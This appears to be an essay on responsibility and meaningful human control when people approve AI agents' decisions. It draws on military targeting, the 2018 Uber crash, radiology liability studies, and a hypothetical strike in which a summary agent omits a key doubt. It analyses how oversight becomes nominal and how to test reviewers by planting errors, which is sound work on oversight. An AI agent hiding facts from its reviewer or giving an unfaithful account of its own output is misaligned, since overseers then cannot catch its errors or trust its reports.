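When a rule requires a human to make the final decision, the approval log contains the name of the person to ask first if nobody stops a harm in time. Her name alone doesn't settle who is responsible. Whether it is fair to blame her depends on what she knew and what she could have done, and in a blended team the agents affect both.

### The responsibility gap

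Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is fairly responsible. His argument has four steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knows the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives.
2. The manual of an ordinary machine tells the operator what the machine will do. She is therefore responsible for the results if it works as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.
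3. A machine that learns changes its own rules while it runs, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can fully predict or control it.
4. For some of its actions, therefore, neither of them can fairly take the blame.

One of his examples is a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the system has changed its own settings since the sale. Such a system learns by trial and error, so occasional mistakes are part of how it works.

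Matthias briefly considered having a human expert check a machine's results and take responsibility for them. He rejected this for a system that diagnoses lung cancer in areas without a specialist, because nobody would need the machine if an expert were available. A blended team does have an expert available, but she cannot check most of what the agents do.

The third step does not fit today's agents exactly, since most language models don't keep learning while people use them. But the conclusion is still serious, because agents plan their own actions and draw on stored memories, and their developers cannot predict what they will do in a particular case.

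In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons. He started from the premise that a war is just only if somebody is justly responsible for the deaths in it, and considered three candidates. The designers built the weapon to make its own choices, so they did not choose the target. Neither did the officer who ordered its use. Blaming officers would make them "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control", in a passage that Danaher (2017) quotes in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*. The machine cannot suffer punishment, so blaming it makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical.

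### Can commanders and organisations fill the gap?

Sparrow's argument about the officer depends on what counts as control. An officer who uses a weapon she knows is erratic cannot predict whom it will kill, but, like the drunk driver, she is responsible because of her earlier decision.

The case is harder when a weapon with an excellent record, tested for years by careful people, kills a family in a way nobody could have foreseen. The officer took a small and reasonable risk, so the deaths may be an accident. Matthias accepts that nobody is to blame if a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover into a hole during a sandstorm, and that society shares the loss. *Responsibility Gaps*, a review article, defines a gap as a case where people strongly intuit more responsibility than the leading theories can assign to anyone. Many people have that intuition about the family and few have it about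 the rover, but a strong wish to blame someone does not prove that anyone deserves blame.

Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility among people at different levels. On this view, a general who deploys a weapon in a city, a colonel who sets its limits and a captain who switches it on each answer for their own decision. This works well if each of them knew enough to decide properly. If every level relied on a reassuring summary from the level below, there may be very little to blame any of them for, even though many people made decisions.

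In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the machines do. A general who signs such a promise has a good reason to test the weapon thoroughly. But a person can promise to take the blame without deserving it, as when a parent pays for a window their child broke.

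Large organisations had similar problems long before AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that responsibility is harder to assign when people and technology share a task in a complex system. If a hospital gives a patient the wrong drug, the pharmacist, the nurse and the manager who bought the software may each have made a small mistake. Some philosophers argue that AI leaves too many responsible people rather than too few. Both can be true of the same case, because several people may each deserve mild criticism for a death that seems to call for much stronger criticism.

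Agents make it harder in one respect to hold someone responsible for a mistake. If a pharmacist makes a mistake with a drug, an investigator can ask her what she was thinking, and she can apologise or lose her licence. If an agent makes the same mistake, the investigator has to look for a person less directly involved, such as the developer or the manager, who may never have thought about that drug.

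Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that there are four responsibility gaps. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain the decision to the people it affected, no official who answers to the public, or nobody who feels obliged to prevent the harm beforehand. These gaps need different remedies. For example, a general who approved an agent's decisions in advance can face a parliamentary committee, but he cannot tell a family why the agent ignored the report that would have saved their son.

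### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest operator similarly protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Elish developed the idea from accidents such as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

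Blame can fall on the operator without anyone planning it, because the operator's mistake comes last and may be on video, while the design decision that made it likely may be in an email from two years earlier.

The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, is a good test of the idea. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed.

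The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 100 metres away. It classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. But Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could lessen a crash but not prevent it, and relied on the driver instead. Vasquez had been looking down for about five seconds and looked up about one second before the impact.

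The investigators found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road, and said her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. They called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop watching a machine that usually works.

Uber had made this more dangerous. It had disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, and had removed the second employee who used to ride in the test cars. It also rarely reviewed its drivers' behaviour afterwards, though it could. Robert Sumwalt, who chaired the NTSB, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that did not put safety first, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults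 Uber, Driver* (2019).

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), the authorities said she was streaming a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said the show was playing on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging programme on another phone. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

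Vasquez fits Elish's description only partly, because she had some control. A driver watching the road could have acted, so it was fair that she bore some responsibility. But it was unfair that only she faced prosecution, because Uber had given her a task that people do badly, taken away the colleague who might have helped and seldom checked how she was doing. The prosecutors may have acted in good faith, since it is much easier to prove that one person looked away than that a company's many decisions amount to a crime.

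### Crimes, commanders and states

The law has three main ways to assign responsibility for an unlawful strike in war, and they differ in what a person must have known.

Individual criminal liability depends most on the person's state of mind. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, an officer commits the war crime of attacking civilians only if she intends to attack them. For the crime of causing excessive civilian harm, she must know that the attack will cause it. The United States, Russia and Israel have not joined the court. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk. Because recklessness can be enough for liability, it matters that the UN mission on the Minab school considered the failure to update the databases worse than negligence.

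An officer who honestly believes a false report usually falls below that threshold. As agents filter more of what she sees, she becomes more likely to be honestly mistaken, so a badly designed team can protect its members from prosecution.

Command responsibility makes a commander liable for crimes by his subordinates if he knew or had reason to know about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine fits AI agents poorly because an agent cannot commit a crime. If an agent's mistake kills civilians and no human subordinate had a guilty mind, there is no crime for the commander to answer for. He may still face discipline for neglecting his duty, since military law often punishes negligence.

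State responsibility does not depend on any individual's guilt. A state answers for what its armed forces do, including with software, and owes reparation if they break the law. Somebody still has to show a breach, for instance that the forces did not do everything feasible to verify a target. That depends partly on what the forces could have found out, but no single person needs to have known it.

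Liability is the best fit for harm by a blended team, but the victims may have no court that will hear them. In the Future of Life Institute's *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?*, the philosopher Peter Asaro says there isn't really liability in war, although the US military could sue a supplier over a bad product. By contrast, some carmakers intend to accept full liability for accidents their automated cars cause, which gives them a reason to make the cars safer.

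### A human chain of command

The UN experts mainly wanted to prevent people from blaming the machine. Under the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025, states and individuals remain responsible for their decisions at all times, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. States must ensure individual accountability, partly by operating autonomous weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control". They must also have effective internal procedures for investigating possible violations of humanitarian law. The draft also recommended understandable interfaces and training to support accountability.

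According to a United Nations transcript, Peru said the draft of 3 September still included the statement about machines and the human chain of command. The final report kept provisions on accountability.

A chain of command ensures that investigators will find a person, who may not be the right one. According to another United Nations transcript, the chair noted while explaining a change of wording that the people who control a weapon may not be the same as those in the wider chain of command. In the launcher case, the engineer who set the alert threshold works for a supplier, so no officer commands him.

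Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that accountability can be meaningful only if people have meaningful control over the weapon. Without that condition, an army could comply by naming an officer for every strike and leaving her to take the blame. The late removal of the reference to traceability, which Human Rights Watch reported, makes this more likely, because an officer without records cannot prove what the system didn't show her.

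### Doctors, AI advice and mock jurors

Doctors who use AI face legal risk whether they follow its advice or reject it. If a doctor follows wrong advice and the patient is harmed, the patient's lawyer can argue that the doctor gave up her own judgement. If the doctor rejects correct advice, the lawyer can show the jury the warning she ignored.

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested how potential jurors judge a radiologist who has missed a bleed in the brain or a lung cancer. Their 2025 experiment had 1,334 American adults, according to *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, by AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology. Each participant read one of five randomly assigned versions of a case and decided whether the radiologist was liable. One version did not mention AI. In the others, an AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some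 of these versions also gave the AI's error rates.

When the AI had found what the radiologist missed, 72.9 per cent of participants held the radiologist liable. Bernstein said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that this could be worse for radiologists than missing something without any AI. Participants were more lenient when the radiologist and the AI had made the same mistake, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. They were also more lenient when they knew the error rates, as AuntMinnie reported in *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

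Error rates matter because a jury sees only the case that went wrong. Suppose an AI flags 100 brain scans for bleeding and only eight show a bleed. A radiologist who correctly dismisses the 92 false alarms and wrongly dismisses one real bleed has done fairly well, but the lawsuit will be about the one missed bleed. A juror who knows that 92 per cent of the flags were false can at least see why the radiologist might have doubted that one.

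In a 2026 experiment by the same team, nearly 300 mock jurors considered the case of a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. The patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan only after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it once without the AI and again with the AI's result. Jurors were significantly more likely to side with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading twice takes longer but should reduce a radiologist's liability.

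The radiologist in the second version missed the bleed twice, so the jurors probably gave credit for effort. Reading the scan first may also help patients, as a similar order of work probably did in the Nairobi clinics, but the experiment measured only how jurors judged the radiologist. AJMC notes that it is unknown whether two readings would help a radiologist whose AI had also missed the bleed.

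Both experiments used short invented cases, whereas real jurors hear experts from each side. Participants in the 2025 experiment also judged only the radiologist, so the results do not show how they would have divided the blame between the radiologist and a hospital that allowed too little time for each scan. Still, if real jurors react similarly, a radiologist who doubts an AI's flag has a legal reason to go along with it, because dismissing a warning can count heavily against the radiologist in court, while an unnecessary follow-up scan rarely leads to a lawsuit.

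### Five people, four agents and two deaths

Suppose the vehicle in the farmyard was a crop sprayer after all. The strike kills the motorcyclist and a farm worker asleep in the barn. The worker had come home after the system took its last clear thermal images. Five people and four agents contributed to the strike, and each contribution would need its own record.

| Contributor | Contribution | Record needed |
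|---|---|---|
| Procurement official | Accepted the software despite a report that its summaries often left out doubts | The test report and the signed acceptance |
| Supplier's engineer | Set a high alert threshold to reduce false alarms, assuming use far from towns | The threshold, its reason and the conditions he assumed |
| Commander | Limited civilian harm but not the age of the images behind the estimate | The order and the advice he received |
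| Operations officer | Left the major alone on watch | The staffing plan and any objections to it |
| Major | Approved the strike after one question | An exact copy of her screen, with times |
| Video agent | Marked the vehicle, with a 15 per cent chance of a crop sprayer | Its original output |
| Estimating agent | Used old images because the newer ones were blurred | Both sets of images and its choice between them |
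| Summary agent | Left out the 15 per cent | Everything it received and everything it passed on |
| Monitoring agent | Did not report the motorcycle | The motorcycle's score and the threshold at that moment |

If the army keeps only the approval log, the inquiry will identify the major and probably nobody else. She then becomes the moral crumple zone. She had even less control than Vasquez, because looking more closely at her screen would not have shown her the doubt about the vehicle.

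The other records also help separate bad luck from negligence. Investigators could run the summary agent 100 times with the same inputs, version and settings. If it leaves out the crop sprayer in 90 runs, ordinary testing would have revealed the problem and somebody should have dealt with it, whereas two omissions would suggest something closer to an accident. An agent's own explanation of an omission is weaker evidence, since it may not describe what produced the summary.

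Sparrow would find a responsibility gap if nobody could have foreseen the omission, but the official could have, because the test report warned about it. The official knew the relevant fact and had a choice, which satisfies Matthias's first step, at least for this part of the harm. The commander shares the responsibility if he received the warning and did nothing, but not if the official never passed it on.

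On Schulzke's view, the official, the commander, the operations officer and the major each answer for their own decisions. The engineer is outside the chain of command, so the army would have to hold him accountable through its contract with the supplier. Under Champagne and Tonkens's proposal, a general who had accepted responsibility in advance would answer for everything. That would settle responsibility quickly, but investigators might then stop looking, leaving the threshold unchanged.

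A criminal court would probably convict nobody. The major believed she was attacking a launcher. The official might have been reckless, but a prosecutor would have to prove that he recognised a serious risk to civilians and accepted it. Proving he knew the summaries might be untidy would not be enough. Command responsibility would not apply unless a subordinate had committed a crime. The state would owe the families reparation if its forces had failed to take feasible precautions, and the families would not need to establish which of the nine contributors was at fault.

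An alert about the motorcycle might have prevented both deaths, but the old images help explain only the worker's death. The engineer is more responsible if he knew that the army would use the system near towns, and less responsible if the army ignored his written conditions. The commander bears more of the responsibility for the worker's death because he relied on an estimate without limiting how old its evidence could be.

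The major's share of the responsibility is small, though she could have asked how old the images were. It would be much larger if her screen had shown the 15 per cent chance that the target was a crop sprayer and she had approved the strike anyway.

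## How to design and test a human decision

The major would also have had a real decision to make if the screen had shown the 15 per cent chance of a crop sprayer. Whether a reviewer has a real decision to make depends largely on how others designed her job. Researchers have proposed many ways to design it better, and most of the evidence for them comes from medicine.

### Before, during and after the click

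A reviewer can record her own judgement before she sees the AI's. She then has to assess the evidence without knowing the AI's answer, and any later change of mind is visible. If she writes "could be farm machinery" and approves the strike a minute later, somebody can ask what changed. This order may have helped the clinicians in Nairobi, but Holbrook's participants usually deferred to the robot even after committing to their own judgement. An army could therefore require a new fact, not just the AI's opinion, before a reviewer switches towards a strike. The reviewer has to make an extra judgement in every case. When agents have found the vehicle, she cannot judge it before they report it, but they can show her the image before the label.

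Access to raw evidence lets the major catch mistakes that agents made between the sensor and the summary. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) collects proposals from 49 specialists in technology, law, politics and the armed forces. They want targeting screens to show the data points that led a system to a target, and to offer several courses of action. They also warn that too much information overwhelms people. A link to 200 leads would satisfy an auditor but wouldn't help someone who has four minutes to decide. The screen would be more useful if it showed the strongest evidence against the recommendation and the best option the agents rejected. The major's three options were all ways to strike, and none was to wait. A separate model or a fixed rule should pick the contrary evidence, because the agent that dropped a fact may overlook it again.

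A second reviewer helps most if she has different information. Two people who read only the same summary will both miss whatever it omits, just as agents that share a database can all make the same mistake. The second reviewer might get the video without the agents' marks, or a telephone line to a nearby patrol. At a UN meeting in June, the political scientist Ingvild Bode, who leads the AutoPractices project, similarly recommended that users be able to check AI outputs against other data and intelligence, partly so that they keep their skills (Bode, 2026). A second review takes extra staff time, and each reviewer may be less careful because she relies on the other, so an organisation might reserve it for irreversible decisions.

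Requiring a written reason for approval makes the reviewer find at least one fact that supports it. But people soon learn a phrase that fits every case, such as "valid target, low risk to civilians". It is better to ask her what would have made her refuse and how she checked for it. An investigator can verify an answer like "People in the yard; watched the video from 02:19 to 02:21". The reason has to be her own, so no agent should draft it. The system should also ask for a reason whether she approves or refuses, because if only refusals needed one, approving would be less work.

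None of this helps a reviewer who will suffer for saying no, as Debby Day said she might at Cigna. In *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, the think tank cep argues that armies deploy AI in an environment where accountability is treated as "an operational liability rather than a governance requirement". An organisation can protect the reviewer by leaving refusals out of performance targets and having somebody outside her chain of command settle disputes. Refusing may then become the safe choice for her, so the organisation should examine a sample of refusals as well as approvals, and judge both by what she could have known. It can check whether the protection is real by finding out what happened to the last ten people who refused.

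Finally, reviewers can practise without AI. This may help them keep their skills, although the colonoscopy studies disagree about how much skill people lose and for how long. Practice also shows how well reviewers judge alone, which an organisation needs to know before it can say what they add. Practice on live cases could harm patients if the AI is better, so past cases with known outcomes are safer.

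### Choosing which decisions need a person

These measures improve a decision already assigned to a human. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), by van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO, offers a method for assigning decisions. The method starts from the rule that people must make every moral decision, meaning any decision that affects human values such as physical safety or privacy. A machine may carry out a moral decision that a person made earlier, as a guided torpedo does.

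The designers first establish what the technology can sense, how it plans and whether it learns. They and military experts then write scenarios, including some in which things go wrong, and ask who decides what, with which information and in how much time. Next, soldiers, ethicists and representatives of civilians look for points where values conflict. For example, using a robot to search a house for terrorists sacrifices the residents' privacy for the neighbourhood's safety, so a person should decide whether to send it in.

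Next, the designers choose among "team design patterns", reusable ways of dividing work. Van Diggelen and colleagues illustrate them with a surveillance drone that sees more when it flies low but intrudes on people below. In one pattern, a person watches the drone's work and takes over when civilians appear. In another, she forbids low flight over civilians before the mission and the drone follows that rule. She can also do both, or the drone can detect a moral question and refer it to her. The researchers suggest settling as much as possible in advance while keeping the ability to make late changes.

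Their rule is hard to apply to a team of agents because it excludes any autonomous machine behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision. Taken literally, it rules out almost every agent that filters evidence, including the one that left the aid worker's message off the officer's screen. Yet one of their patterns has AI predict risks and assess civilian harm alongside a person. The method is easier to defend if designers treat filtering as one of the points where values conflict and have a person decide what the filter must never drop.

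Van Diggelen and colleagues propose evaluating a design by measuring whether people feel in control, have the expertise, time and awareness to decide well, and afterwards consider the team's decisions ethical. They tried part of this with eight soldiers, who walked on a treadmill through a virtual town after an explosion in a block of flats. Each imagined team had three soldiers and five unarmed robot dogs. Some soldiers said control mattered but should not mean approving many of the robot's actions. They felt less in control when the robot was out of sight, so the researchers added a requirement to show where it was and what it was doing. At a workshop a week later, the soldiers pointed out that a camera 70 centimetres above the ground would miss victims whom a standing person could see.

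The trial produced good design ideas, but it was meant to gather opinions and did not count how many of the robot's mistakes the soldiers caught. Opinions are weak evidence of control. The major probably felt in control, and the officer at the warehouse would have thought her decision was ethical until she learned about the sixty people inside.

### Turning "sufficient" into a number

Jurriaan van Diggelen was also a member of a NATO research group whose report on meaningful human control came out on 14 January 2026. According to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*, the report presents 17 approaches, from technical design to training, and concludes that control needs attention throughout a system's life. *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that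 connects a person and her machine to organisations, societies and even the Earth and space. The model is meant to help designers balance local and global perspectives, but it is too broad to help an engineer decide what to put on a screen.

The group's draft requirements are more practical. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish say the group based them on six aspects of control. A person needs freedom to choose, the ability to change what the system does, time, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the ability to predict its behaviour. One requirement is that the system "provide [sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand, decide and act. Each project must replace the bracketed words with something measurable and add a test, which will often involve real users.

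For the major's system, an army might require 19 out of 20 trained officers to be able to find the main doubt about a target and the age of the images within 60 seconds. Engineers can build to that requirement, and the army can reject software that fails it. But whoever sets the numbers can choose easy ones, so the supplier should not set them. Boardman and McNeish also warn that people may control each system separately and still lose control of the combination.

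Bode asks the same of everyone who shapes the system. The AutoPractices Project defines human agency as the capacity to understand and foresee what a system will do, to decide in time and to act in a way that affects its use. Bode calls control nominal when people seem to perform important functions but lack the time, information or mental capacity for them. One remedy is a channel for users to contest a system's outputs and reach the people who built it. The engineer who set the alert threshold would then hear from officers who never got a warning about a motorcycle. The toolkit has more than 50 practices, including independent tests of suppliers' claims, and an army with few specialists will have to choose among them.

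Annett and Giordano also argue that some delay is worth designing in, because AI removes the friction that used to force commanders to pause and reflect. Under their proposal, SYNTHComm, an operation that crosses a set threshold of escalation must stop at a human checkpoint. They also want understandable outputs and decision logs that outsiders can audit. The human's task changes with the machine's autonomy. When software advises, the human questions its assumptions, and when it carries out tasks, the human has enforced reviews and fixed points for intervention. With the most autonomous systems, control has to come from testing and limits set before deployment.

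They do not say where to set the thresholds, and they report no test. By their own argument, a checkpoint just before a strike comes too late. In the farmyard case, a better time for it would have been when agents began to treat a long vehicle under netting as a launcher.

### Planting errors

Testers can check whether any of these designs works by planting known errors among real proposals in an exercise and counting how many the team catches. Anthropic did something similar when it slipped one dangerous command into each programmer's session.

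The number of planted errors determines how low a miss rate the test can show. To be 95 per cent confident that its reviewers miss fewer than 5 per cent of errors, an army needs them to catch all of 59 planted errors. Reviewers who missed 5 per cent would have less than a 5 per cent chance (0.95^59) of doing so. To show with the same confidence that they miss fewer than 1 per cent, the army needs them to catch all of 299.

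Requiring a perfect score in a small test fails many good reviewers. Reviewers who miss only 2 per cent of errors are better than the 5 per cent standard requires, but they would catch all 59 planted errors only about 30 per cent of the time. A test with 181 planted errors that allows up to four misses gives the army the same assurance about the 5 per cent limit, and these reviewers would pass it about 70 per cent of the time. Testers must set the number of planted errors and allowed misses beforehand, because weak reviewers can pass if testers keep adding errors until the result looks good.

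Errors should also be fairly rare, because someone who finds a mistake in every second proposal will stay unusually alert. If one proposal in 20 contains an error, a test with 59 errors needs 1,180 proposals, which take 59 hours to review at three minutes each. A test with 299 errors takes 299 hours.

The errors in a test must differ from each other. A test with 59 crop sprayers shows only whether the reviewer can recognise crop sprayers. Some errors should be in the sensor data, some in the summary and some in the ranking of options, so that testers learn where each kind goes unnoticed. Testers should count an error as caught only if the team stops it in time. They must also count the correct proposals that the reviewer rejects, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

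### Reading an override rate

Organisations often have a figure that is easier to collect, the share of recommendations that people override. This override rate alone doesn't show how well people catch the AI's mistakes. Suppose the doctors at each of two hospitals review 1,000 recommendations and override 20, a rate of 2 per cent. At one hospital, the AI made 20 mistakes and the doctors caught them all. At the other, it made 100 mistakes and the doctors overrode recommendations more or less at random, catching two mistakes and overturning 18 correct recommendations.

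A very low override rate is just as ambiguous, because the AI may be excellent or the doctors may not be checking its recommendations. A manager can learn more from changes in the rate. If an update doubles the AI's errors and the rate stays the same, the doctors are probably not noticing the errors. Setting a target for overrides would make things worse, since doctors can meet it by rejecting any recommendation, right or wrong.

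### A hospital team on trial

In an invented hospital, AI agents help decide whether emergency patients go to intensive care, to a ward or home. One agent reads the records, another predicts who will get worse, and a third writes a summary and a recommendation. A doctor makes the final decision. The dangerous errors are those that give a patient too little care.

The hospital sets its standards before the test. It wants 95 per cent confidence that doctors miss fewer than 5 per cent of dangerous errors. They may overturn at most 3 per cent of sound recommendations, and nine decisions in ten must take less than five minutes.

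Twelve doctors each review recommendations for 100 past cases during simulated shifts. Of the 1,200 recommendations, 60 contain planted errors. The doctors know there may be errors but not how many. They catch 42 and miss 18, or 30 per cent. They also overturn 23 of the 1,140 sound recommendations, so they override 65 in all, or 5.4 per cent. This is close to the actual error rate of 5 per cent, so a manager who compared only those two rates might not realise that the doctors had missed any errors.

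Thirteen of the 18 misses involve an important finding that the summary left out, so the hospital changes the design. Doctors now read the nurse's first notes and record their own decision before they see the agents' recommendation. A separate program searches the whole record and displays the finding that most strongly contradicts that recommendation. The hospital runs a second test on new cases, with 181 planted errors and a limit of four misses.

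| Planted error | Caught in first test | Caught in second test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value in the summary | 18 of 20 | 60 of 60 |
| Important finding left out | 7 of 20 | 57 of 61 |
| Correct facts, wrong conclusion | 17 of 20 | 60 of 60 |

The doctors miss exactly four errors, so the team passes. They wrongly overturn 69 of 3,439 sound recommendations, or 2 per cent, and nine in ten decisions take less than four and a half minutes.

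The hospital also has to check that the doctors prevent more harm than they cause. According to its records, the agents recommend too little care for 2 per cent of patients, or 200 in 10,000. If doctors catch real errors as often as planted ones, they will miss about 4 of the 200. But in 10 of the 69 cases where doctors wrongly overturned a recommendation, their decision would have left the patient with too little care, which adds about 29 errors per 10,000 patients. The number of patients who get too little care would fall from 200 to about 33 in 10,000, and the doctors would cause most of the remaining errors. The hospital can study those ten cases to find out why the doctors got them wrong.

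The doctors passed overall, but they missed four of the 61 findings that the summary had left out, and no other errors. Their true miss rate for such omissions could be as high as 14 per cent. The result applies to the group and not to individual doctors, because each doctor faced only about 15 planted errors. A doctor who caught all 15 might still miss up to 18 per cent of errors in the long run.

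The hospital should therefore approve the system for choosing between a ward and intensive care, but not for sending patients home. Ward nurses can notice that a patient is getting worse and move him, but at home there may be nobody to notice. Until the doctors pass a separate test on missing findings, a doctor who has not seen the recommendation should read the full record before any patient goes home.

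### Outside the exercise

These results may not hold under real stress, because no lives are at risk in an exercise. With a real patient, a doctor may search less carefully out of fear, or she may concentrate harder. The doctors also knew they were being tested. The hospital could reduce this problem by planting a few errors during ordinary shifts, with a safeguard that stops any of them from reaching a patient. An army would find it much harder to run such a test with live weapons.

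Testing can also miss rare errors. If an agent makes a certain mistake once in 100,000 cases, the chance that it will occur naturally among the 3,620 cases of the second test is less than 4 per cent. Testers can plant it only if they have thought of it. A 2024 concept note from the UK government warns that models trained on hypothetical scenarios may behave uncertainly in volatile environments. Participants in a workshop at C2COE, NATO's centre for command and control, proposed wargames that fully include the new technology. These could help because an opponent who is trying to win may find a deception that the testers never considered. Real errors may also be much rarer than one in 20, and a doctor who has not seen one for a month may be less alert than the doctors in the test.

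A test result also applies only to the version of the agents, screen and staffing that was tested. The AutoPractices Project recommends reviewing and retesting systems after updates. If the supplier changes the model every month, repeating the second test would take each of the twelve doctors about 15 hours a month. The hospital could refuse most updates, or use a test of 59 errors for smaller updates. But an agent with a memory can change without an update, and doctors who have watched it succeed for half a year may check it less. The approval should therefore expire on a fixed date, even if the software hasn't been updated.
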